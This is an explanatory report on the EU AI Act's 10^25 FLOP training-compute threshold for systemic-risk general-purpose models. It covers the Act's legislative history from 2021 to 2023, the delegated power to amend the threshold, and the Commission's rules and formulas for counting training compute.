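# Compute thresholds and delegated acts in the EU AI Act's rules on systemic-risk AI models

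## What the systemic-risk rules are and who makes them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted a much-changed version in 2024, which entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many of those applications run, with stricter duties for the most capable models, known in the Act as models "with systemic risk".

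If a developer uses more than 10^25 floating point operations to train a general-purpose model, the model is legally presumed to belong to the stricter, systemic-risk class. Parliament and the Council wrote this threshold into the AI Act and gave the Commission power to change it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, still gives the original figure.

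The EU regulates AI mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which gives it the power to keep the internal market uniform. According to the recitals of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which set out the legislature's reasons, some member states were already exploring national rules on AI, and diverging rules could split the market. The law also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

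### General-purpose models and the stricter class

The rules for an AI system depend on its use. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. Nine practices are illegal, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Most other systems have light obligations or none.

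A general-purpose model fits badly into that scheme, because the same model can be used in a chatbot, a coding tool and a CV sorter. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter for such models. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations, with rules that depend on what a model can do. The briefing's examples of general-purpose models are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

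The exact definitions are in Article 3, which is reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a full text of the Act with the 2026 changes marked. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The rules apply to providers from any country, including American and Chinese developers.

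Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

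The definition of systemic risk explains why the legislature wanted a second class. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies selling products based on it. A dangerous capability in a widely used model can turn up in thousands of products whose makers had no part in training it, whereas a dangerous flaw in one CV sorter affects only the people who apply through it.

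High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that met it in one year may fall well short two years later. The 10^25 compute threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, and much of the argument over the threshold starts from that mismatch.

Under Article 51, a model can enter the class in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which is the route the presumption applies to, or the Commission can designate it based on criteria such as its number of users and its results on capability tests. This report calls a model that enters by either route a "systemic-risk model".

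### What 10^25 operations amounts to

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In decimal, 3.14 would be 314 × 10^-2. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is in practice one addition or multiplication of such numbers, though the Act's definition covers any mathematical operation or assignment that involves them.

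Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, as it processes a large body of data. Each adjustment takes many operations, and training compute is the total number of operations used in training. The threshold applies to this total, not to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works.

10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second nonstop, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years. A thousand of them working together would take about 116 days, and ten thousand would take under twelve.

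A small change in the exponent makes a large difference to the threshold. A threshold of 10^24 would be a tenth of the present one, and 10^26 would be ten times as high. In the example above, raising the exponent from 25 to 26 would increase the time the ten thousand chips need from twelve days to nearly four months.

### The extra duties and the fines

Providers of systemic-risk models have four duties on top of the basic ones, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision:

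- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
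- They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

Article 55 sets broad obligations and gives little idea of how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides more detail, and providers may rely on it to show that they comply. Those that do not follow the code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Formal European standards would offer more legal certainty, since a provider that followed them would be presumed to comply, but the European Parliament briefing notes that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

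Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion would face a maximum of €3 billion. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the rules, refusing to hand over documents, denying the Commission access to a model for evaluation, and ignoring a Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Systemic-risk models carry more duties, but the maximum fine is the same for all general-purpose models.

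### The institutions

The EU's legislature consists of Parliament, whose members are directly elected by EU citizens, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both must approve a law like the AI Act.

The Commission proposes EU laws and supervises how companies and governments apply many of them. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate legal body. Article 3 defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

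The AI Board consists of one representative per member state. It advises the Commission and the member states and gives opinions on warnings about particular models, but it cannot veto the Commission's response to those warnings. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of all AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that the Commission may act on.

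### Five legal instruments

EU institutions use several kinds of legal act, and the differences between them decide who has a say over the threshold. Five matter here.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Sets binding law for the whole EU, such as the AI Act | Parliament or the Council, by refusing to adopt it |
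| Delegated act | The Commission | Supplements or amends non-essential parts of a regulation, such as the 10^25 figure | Parliament or the Council, by objecting within three months (extendable by three) |
| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member state representatives | Settles how to apply a regulation without changing its text | The committee, by a qualified majority against the draft |
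| Individual decision | The Commission | Binds a particular addressee, for example by designating a model or fining a provider | No other institution beforehand; the EU courts afterwards |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Explain how the Commission reads the law | Nobody, though a court may read the law differently |

The EU's Court of Justice can annul any binding act in the table that is unlawful. It can also cancel, reduce or increase fines under the AI Act.

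The recent amendments to the AI Act are an example of how a regulation is passed. The Commission proposed them in November 2025. Three advisory or specialist bodies, including the European Central Bank, gave opinions, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a text dated 8 July 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council could also have used them to change the 10^25 threshold without a delegated act, but they left it unchanged.

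The Commission writes both delegated and implementing acts. A delegated act can change the words or numbers of the regulation, so it goes before Parliament and the Council. An implementing act leaves the regulation unchanged and goes before national officials. The Commission must use implementing acts, for instance, to set up the scientific panel and the procedure for fines.

Guidelines have the least legal force but still matter a good deal in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines on general-purpose models explain how to identify the provider when several companies develop a model together, which actions count as placing a model on the market, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Courts don't have to accept those answers, but the Commission decides whom to investigate and fine, so a provider that ignores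 them is relying on winning in court.

### When the rules apply

An EU law can be in force for some time before anyone has to obey it. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has 13 June 2024 as the date of signature of the AI Act and 12 July 2024 as the date of publication. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties then began in stages:

| Date | What changed or will change for model providers |
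|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose and systemic-risk models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to investigate and fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into line |

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. The 2026 amendments moved the dates for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had therefore held its enforcement powers for only four months, and a developer whose model reached the EU market before August 2025 still had until summer 2027 to comply.

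## How 10^25 came to be written into the law

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It put the duties on companies that sold finished systems for high-risk uses, and the suppliers of any pre-trained models inside those systems only had to cooperate with those companies "as appropriate". According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), an analysis from the weeks after the final deal, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as programs that classify images. Training compute entered the negotiations only in the autumn of 2023.

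### Two positions without a threshold

The presidency of the Council rotates every six months, and the Council's treatment of general-purpose AI changed with it. The Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in late 2021. In 2022 the French presidency extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted its negotiating position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022. It kept the French approach but left the details to a later implementing act. According to Kutterer, deferring the details avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. Under the Council's position, a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

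OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier. By January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, and Parliament, which was moving more slowly than the Council, had time to react. Its position, adopted on 14 June 2023, added an Article 28b on "foundation models", a common name for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, among other things, with independent experts involved. They would also have to register each model in an EU database, and providers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted data they had trained on, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. These duties applied regardless of a model's risk category, as the law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *AI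 Act at risk* (2023).

The Council's rules depended on how customers used a system, and Parliament's covered every foundation model, so neither side needed a way to pick out the most powerful models.

### The plan for "very capable" models

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law in three-way meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, had to find a compromise. On 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue, it sent the member states' ambassadors its plan, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" ones would also need outside testers and a risk management system, as would general-purpose systems with a very large number of users.

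The presidency defined very capable models as those whose capabilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. It explained that no tools existed to predict or measure such capabilities, so researchers had turned to proxies such as training compute. It proposed no figure for the threshold but suggested setting it at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the rules would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force. A model above the threshold would be presumed very capable. Its provider would have to notify the planned AI Office but could contest the presumption, and the Office could exceptionally include a model below the threshold. The Commission would later define proper measuring tools in implementing acts, and the threshold would be updated accordingly. The presidency acknowledged that the proxy rested on very recent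 research that covered only large language models.

Kutterer traces the idea of regulating capable models by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and quotes a prominent paper of July 2023 that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of the point at which a model might show "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

Industry attacked the plan immediately. Google's October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), argued that more compute goes with more capability only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. It said that better algorithms were letting developers reach the same performance with less compute, and that small models such as Mistral 7B were doing surprisingly well. It also argued that two models trained with equal compute would not be equally safe if only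 one had been carefully tested. That example doesn't undermine the threshold, which would only decide which providers had to do the testing. The point about efficiency is stronger, and the presidency had partly conceded it by planning for updates and for exceptions below the threshold.

Google wanted performance tests instead, comparing them to crash tests for cars, but it admitted that such tests were "not commonly established or defined". The presidency agreed that nobody could yet measure the relevant capabilities well, and concluded that the law needed a temporary stand-in. Google thought voluntary codes should work out the metrics, because any indicator fixed in law would soon be out of date.

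On 24 October a group of European AI associations and three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, rejected the compute definition as inadequate, impractical and not future-proof. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they claimed there was no correlation between FLOP and capabilities, a stronger claim than Google's. They also described the measure as operations per second, whereas the presidency meant the total number of operations used in training. They proposed exempting sufficiently open models and putting the heavier duties on closed ones.

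### France, Germany and Italy object

Negotiators agreed on a tiered approach at the trilogue on 24 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. The agreement broke down at a technical meeting on 10 November, when several large member states, including France and Germany, asked the presidency to withdraw the proposed rules and Parliament's representatives walked out. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* links the dispute to European start-ups such as Mistral, which feared that the Act would stifle them.

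France, Germany and Italy then proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. According to press reports collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* entry on the paper, sanctions would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. A threshold would be of little use in such a scheme, because no developers would need to be sorted into a class with binding duties.

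On 19 November the Commission circulated a possible compromise that kept the tiers but let providers of systemic-risk models work through codes of practice. A further technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the talks were still blocked because France, Germany and Italy opposed the presidency's tiered approach.

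### From 10^26 to 10^25

The next day the presidency sent the ambassadors draft articles in a second note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the October note. The draft had the class of models "with systemic risk" and the definition of high-impact capabilities that is now in the Act. It presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training took more than "10~26" FLOP, evidently a misprint for 10^26. It also presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market through its reach. The Commission could update both numbers by implementing act.

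The reports that 10^26 came before 10^25 are therefore correct. Kutterer writes that the trilogue debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

By 6 December, when the last trilogue began, the figure had dropped to 10^25 in the leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Unlike in the November draft, the number of business users no longer triggers a presumption by itself and moves to an annex of criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model. The Commission would also change the threshold by delegated act instead of implementing act, and could use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators.

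That last change settled a dispute between the institutions. In the November note, the presidency had listed six powers for which the Council wanted implementing acts and Parliament wanted delegated acts. Two of them concerned the threshold and the designation criteria. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they give member states more involvement, but it warned the ambassadors that it would have to concede some of the six to get a deal.

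The trilogue opened at 3pm on 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over pressure from France, Germany and Italy. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that models above 10^25 would automatically count as systemic. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December. *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explained that they had agreed on principles and not on a full text, which is unusual in EU lawmaking.

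Neither draft gives a reason for its figure or shows who asked for the lower one. The clearest explanation came from Commission officials at a press briefing after the deal, as reported in TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* (2023). They said the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models, and that 10^25 was a starting point the Commission could change. They also said the negotiators had not discussed whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini exceeded that figure.

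Anyone aiming at the current frontier presumably had some idea of where those two models stood, but there was no official list. Kutterer assumed that the threshold covered GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published that model's training compute.

The officials' explanation also differs from the presidency's October plan, which was to target models that did not yet exist. The threshold may have changed from 10^26 to 10^25 because the aim changed from future models to models already on the market, though this is an inference from the two explanations.

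Some critics thought even the lower figure was too high. On 9 December, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) welcomed the deal as a step in the right direction but warned that models trained with only 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks "that cannot be left to self-regulation".

### From Article 52a to Article 51

Officials and lawyers turned the deal into a full text over the following weeks, and the member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 2 February 2024. The classification rule was then Article 52a, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*. The main steps in its drafting were these:

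| Text | Compute figure | Number of users | How the Commission updates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 17 October 2023 | None, but aimed at the best models of 2024/25 | Separate tier for widely used systems | After defining measuring tools in implementing acts |
| Draft of 28 November 2023 | 10^26 | Presumption at 10,000 business users | It may adopt implementing acts |
| Draft of 6 December 2023 | 10^25 | One of the criteria for designation | It may adopt delegated acts |
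| Article 52a, early 2024 | 10^25 | One of the criteria for designation | It "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" |
| Article 51, final | 10^25 | One of the criteria for designation | As in Article 52a |

The change from "is empowered to adopt" in December to "shall adopt" in Article 52a turned a permission into something closer to a duty. The Commission must act when necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", but the drafters did not define when that is.

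Article 52a changed little before becoming the final Article 51. In the European Commission's text, the final article uses "computation" where the draft used "compute", and it requires a designation decision to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII. The December draft already linked designation to those criteria in its article on procedure.

Recital 111 still reflects the November draft. It describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", although Article 51 no longer includes reach as a separate route to classification.

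Parliament and the Council thus decided themselves that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. They left it to the Commission to revise the figure, add benchmarks and indicators, update the designation criteria in the annex, and decide on individual models.

### Why put a number in the text?

The documents explain why lawmakers chose compute better than why they wrote a specific figure into the law. The presidency's reason for using compute in October was that capabilities could not yet be measured. According to the recital, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, which supports using a test that works before release. After the deal, the European Commission (2023) said the negotiators had "aligned on clear definitions that give legal certainty to model developers".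 This comes closest to a stated reason for a precise figure, although it referred to the definitions in general.

The legislature could have named compute as the trigger and let the Commission set the number, much as the Council had left the details to it in 2022. The legislature probably had three reasons not to.

The first is that with a figure in the Act, the duty to notify could work without further legislation. The December draft gave a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model met the conditions. A provider can count its own operations, but it cannot easily tell whether its model matches its competitors' best models.

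Putting a number in the law also settled how far the rules reached, just after three large governments had tried to remove them. If the Commission had been left to choose a threshold between 10^21 and 10^26, the same governments and companies would have fought again over its draft. Parliament in particular had reason to avoid this, since it had written its own requirements for foundation models directly into the law.

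The third is bargaining. Between 28 November and 6 December, the compute threshold fell tenfold, Parliament got the delegated acts it wanted, and the automatic trigger for widely used models disappeared. Parliament seems to have traded that trigger for a lower compute threshold and more control over later changes. The drafts are consistent with this but do not prove it, and the lower threshold could equally have come from a technical estimate of how much compute the leading models had used.

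Fixing the number had a drawback that Google had pointed out in October and that later critics took up. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on one way of building a product. The original proposal had followed that principle by regulating uses of AI. The negotiators addressed the problem with the delegated power, which they drafted expressly with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" in mind.

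## What the presumption does and how compute is counted

The compute presumption in Article 51(2) applies to only one of the two routes into the systemic-risk class. In the European Commission's consolidated text, that route is Article 51(1)(a), which covers models with high-impact capabilities, evaluated using suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The other route, Article 51(1)(b), covers models that the Commission designates.

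Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because this is more than 10^25, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The model therefore meets point (a) and counts as a systemic-risk model without any official decision, and its provider owes the extra duties of Article 55. The provider must notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption, but the duties apply in the meantime.

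The presumption works in one direction only. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, may still match the best models and so meet point (a). Its provider has no official way to find out, because the Act leaves the tools and benchmarks to later delegated acts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), until the Commission adopts such an act, a provider has to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model already in the class. In practice, then, a model below the threshold will enter the class only if the Commission designates it.

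### Capability and systemic risk

Under point (a), a model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, the standard in Article 3(64). This test doesn't depend on how many people use the model or what products contain it, even though the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) refers to market effects and to harm that spreads along the value chain.

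The Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities might, exceptionally, pose no systemic risk, but the provider has to demonstrate this. Safety measures don't count as proof, because in the Commission's view a model whose risks need mitigating still poses those risks. The definition could also be read as requiring someone to show the risk separately.

Philipp Hacker, who criticised the threshold as too high in 2023, has since attacked the link between capability and risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that the Act recognises a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should be systemic only when a frontier model causes it. They draw on finance, where researchers who studied bank runs and the 2008 crisis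 looked more at how failures spread between institutions than at the properties of any one bank. They would judge a risk by how large the expected damage is, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is reversible, and how far it could spread through connected systems. By those criteria, a small model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants could pose a systemic risk, while a very large model that hardly anyone uses might not.

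A drawback of this approach is that nobody can observe how widely a model has spread until after its release, whereas a provider can estimate compute before training starts. The criticism therefore weakens the definition in Article 3(65) more than it weakens the case for using compute as an early trigger. Lowering the threshold would not answer the criticism, because the definition would still tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, but Hacker and colleagues think the designation criteria are tied to the same definition.

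The presumption also depends on the factual claim that more training compute makes a model more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines the evidence for this claim. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and its views are not the Commission's. It cites data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token, the word or piece of a word that comes next in a text. The link is much weaker for particular skills. In one experiment it describes, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school maths problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Compute is thus a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any single dangerous skill.

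### What goes into the total

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" without listing what that includes. Recital 111 adds that it covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives three examples:

- Pre-training is the long initial run on a large body of data.
- Synthetic data generation means using a model to produce training material.
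- Fine-tuning is shorter further training that specialises a model or shapes its behaviour.

The Commission set out the details in guidelines it published two weeks before the duties began in August 2025. A provider must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines did not have to go before Parliament or the Council, as a delegated act would, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

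| Compute spent on | Counts? | The Commission's rule or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Anything that directly updates the parameters counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Rejected samples count too |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | This covers merging models and starting from existing weights |
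| Training a "parent" model for distillation | No | A provider may leave it out |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | A provider may leave it out |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | They help only through what people learn from them |

The rule on rejected samples can add a lot to the total. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

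Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the parent. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, keep it in-house, and release a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent's training would not count towards the smaller model's total, although it may explain much of the smaller model's ability. The compute used to generate private training examples with the parent would still count. The Commission elsewhere lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it may be able to treat the two as a single model.

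The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of the main pre-training run as part of that model's life, and expects the provider to track compute throughout. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training. Since the recital mentions only compute used before deployment, a provider could challenge this reading in court.

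Erben and colleagues propose a partly different rule, which would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that could just as well train another model. Otherwise, they argue, a company that generates its data in-house would have a higher total than one that buys the same data. The Commission's rule is closer to the recital, which names synthetic data generation.

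The two approaches agree on a case in which generating the data takes far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting the parameter updates alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it would not have been a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models with similar methods.

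### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies train an existing model further, and the Commission doesn't want each of them to become a provider with its own duties. Under its indicative limit, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model counts as one too.

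The limit is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A fixed limit would apply to a company that adapts a large model but not to one that trains a small model on the same data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, this gives companies that do know the figure a higher limit when they modify very large models. If the original was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this may use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, nearly four times as much as a company that doesn't.

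The rule can also leave a model above the threshold with no provider responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the first company is still below the threshold and the second has used less than a third of the original amount. Under the indicative test, neither has to comply with the systemic-risk duties. If the second company had added 3 × 10^24, it would have become the provider, and since the compute used to train the original weights counts, the new model would presumably have crossed the threshold. The Commission can depart from an indicative test in a particular case, but a company planning a training run can't be sure when it will.

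### Two formulas

Providers may choose how to estimate their compute, and the guidelines describe two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

**C = N × L × H × U**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

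A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. H therefore has to be the peak speed for the number format the developer used.

The architecture-based method starts from the model:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

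This formula is for dense transformers, the standard type of language model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so P should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, setting P to the full trillion would overstate its compute 20-fold.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

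Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published its size and training data. It is a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues also report a more detailed calculation that includes the extra compute long texts require. It gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. They estimate that one stage of fine-tuning added only about 3.5 × 10^23, or 1% of the pre-training compute.

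Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and the Commission uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the H100 in its own examples. Together the chips could do at most 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. Meta could take the length of the run and the utilisation from its logs. An outsider can make a rough check with typical values: Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a large run at two to four months. Three months (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation gives:

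16,384 × (7.78 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a third higher than the architecture-based figure. Two months at 20% utilisation would give 1.7 × 10^25, and four months at 60% would give 1.0 × 10^26, so the hardware estimate depends heavily on the values used for time and utilisation. To match the architecture-based figure of 3.8 × 10^25, the chips would need 68 days at 40% utilisation, which is within the usual range. The model exceeds the threshold under all of these assumptions.

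### How the count decides who is covered

The choice of method does not affect the legal status of a model that far above the threshold, but it can change the status of a model close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The same model might come out at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other.

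The Commission requires an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The typical gap between the methods is larger than that. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin, so a provider acting in good faith could report a figure below the threshold for a model that had crossed it. Erben and colleagues propose that providers use both methods and take the geometric mean, which would put the model in the example at about 9.4 × 10^24.

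The rules on what to include can have a larger effect than the choice of formula. The table shows an invented model under the Commission's rules and those of Erben and colleagues, with all figures in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Activity | Compute used | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
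| Failed experiments | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12.8** | **10.5** | **8.0** |

The threshold is 10 in these units, so the model is in the class under the Commission's rules but not under the alternative rules. If the developer published its synthetic data, the total under the Commission's rules would also fall to 8.0, although the model would be just as capable.

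Similarly, if a developer combines three separately trained models, each of which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the Commission's rules is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, because combining models adds less capability than the extra compute suggests. They admit that their rule could let developers hide compute by joining one large model with several slightly smaller ones.

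The exclusions also affect which formula is practical. Hardware logs record whatever ran on the chips, including evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, and they can't easily separate tasks that ran on the same chip at the same time. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a developer's techniques, but they warn that it doesn't suit rules that treat each technique differently, as the Commission's do. A developer that relies on logs would have to subtract the excluded work or report a total that is too high.

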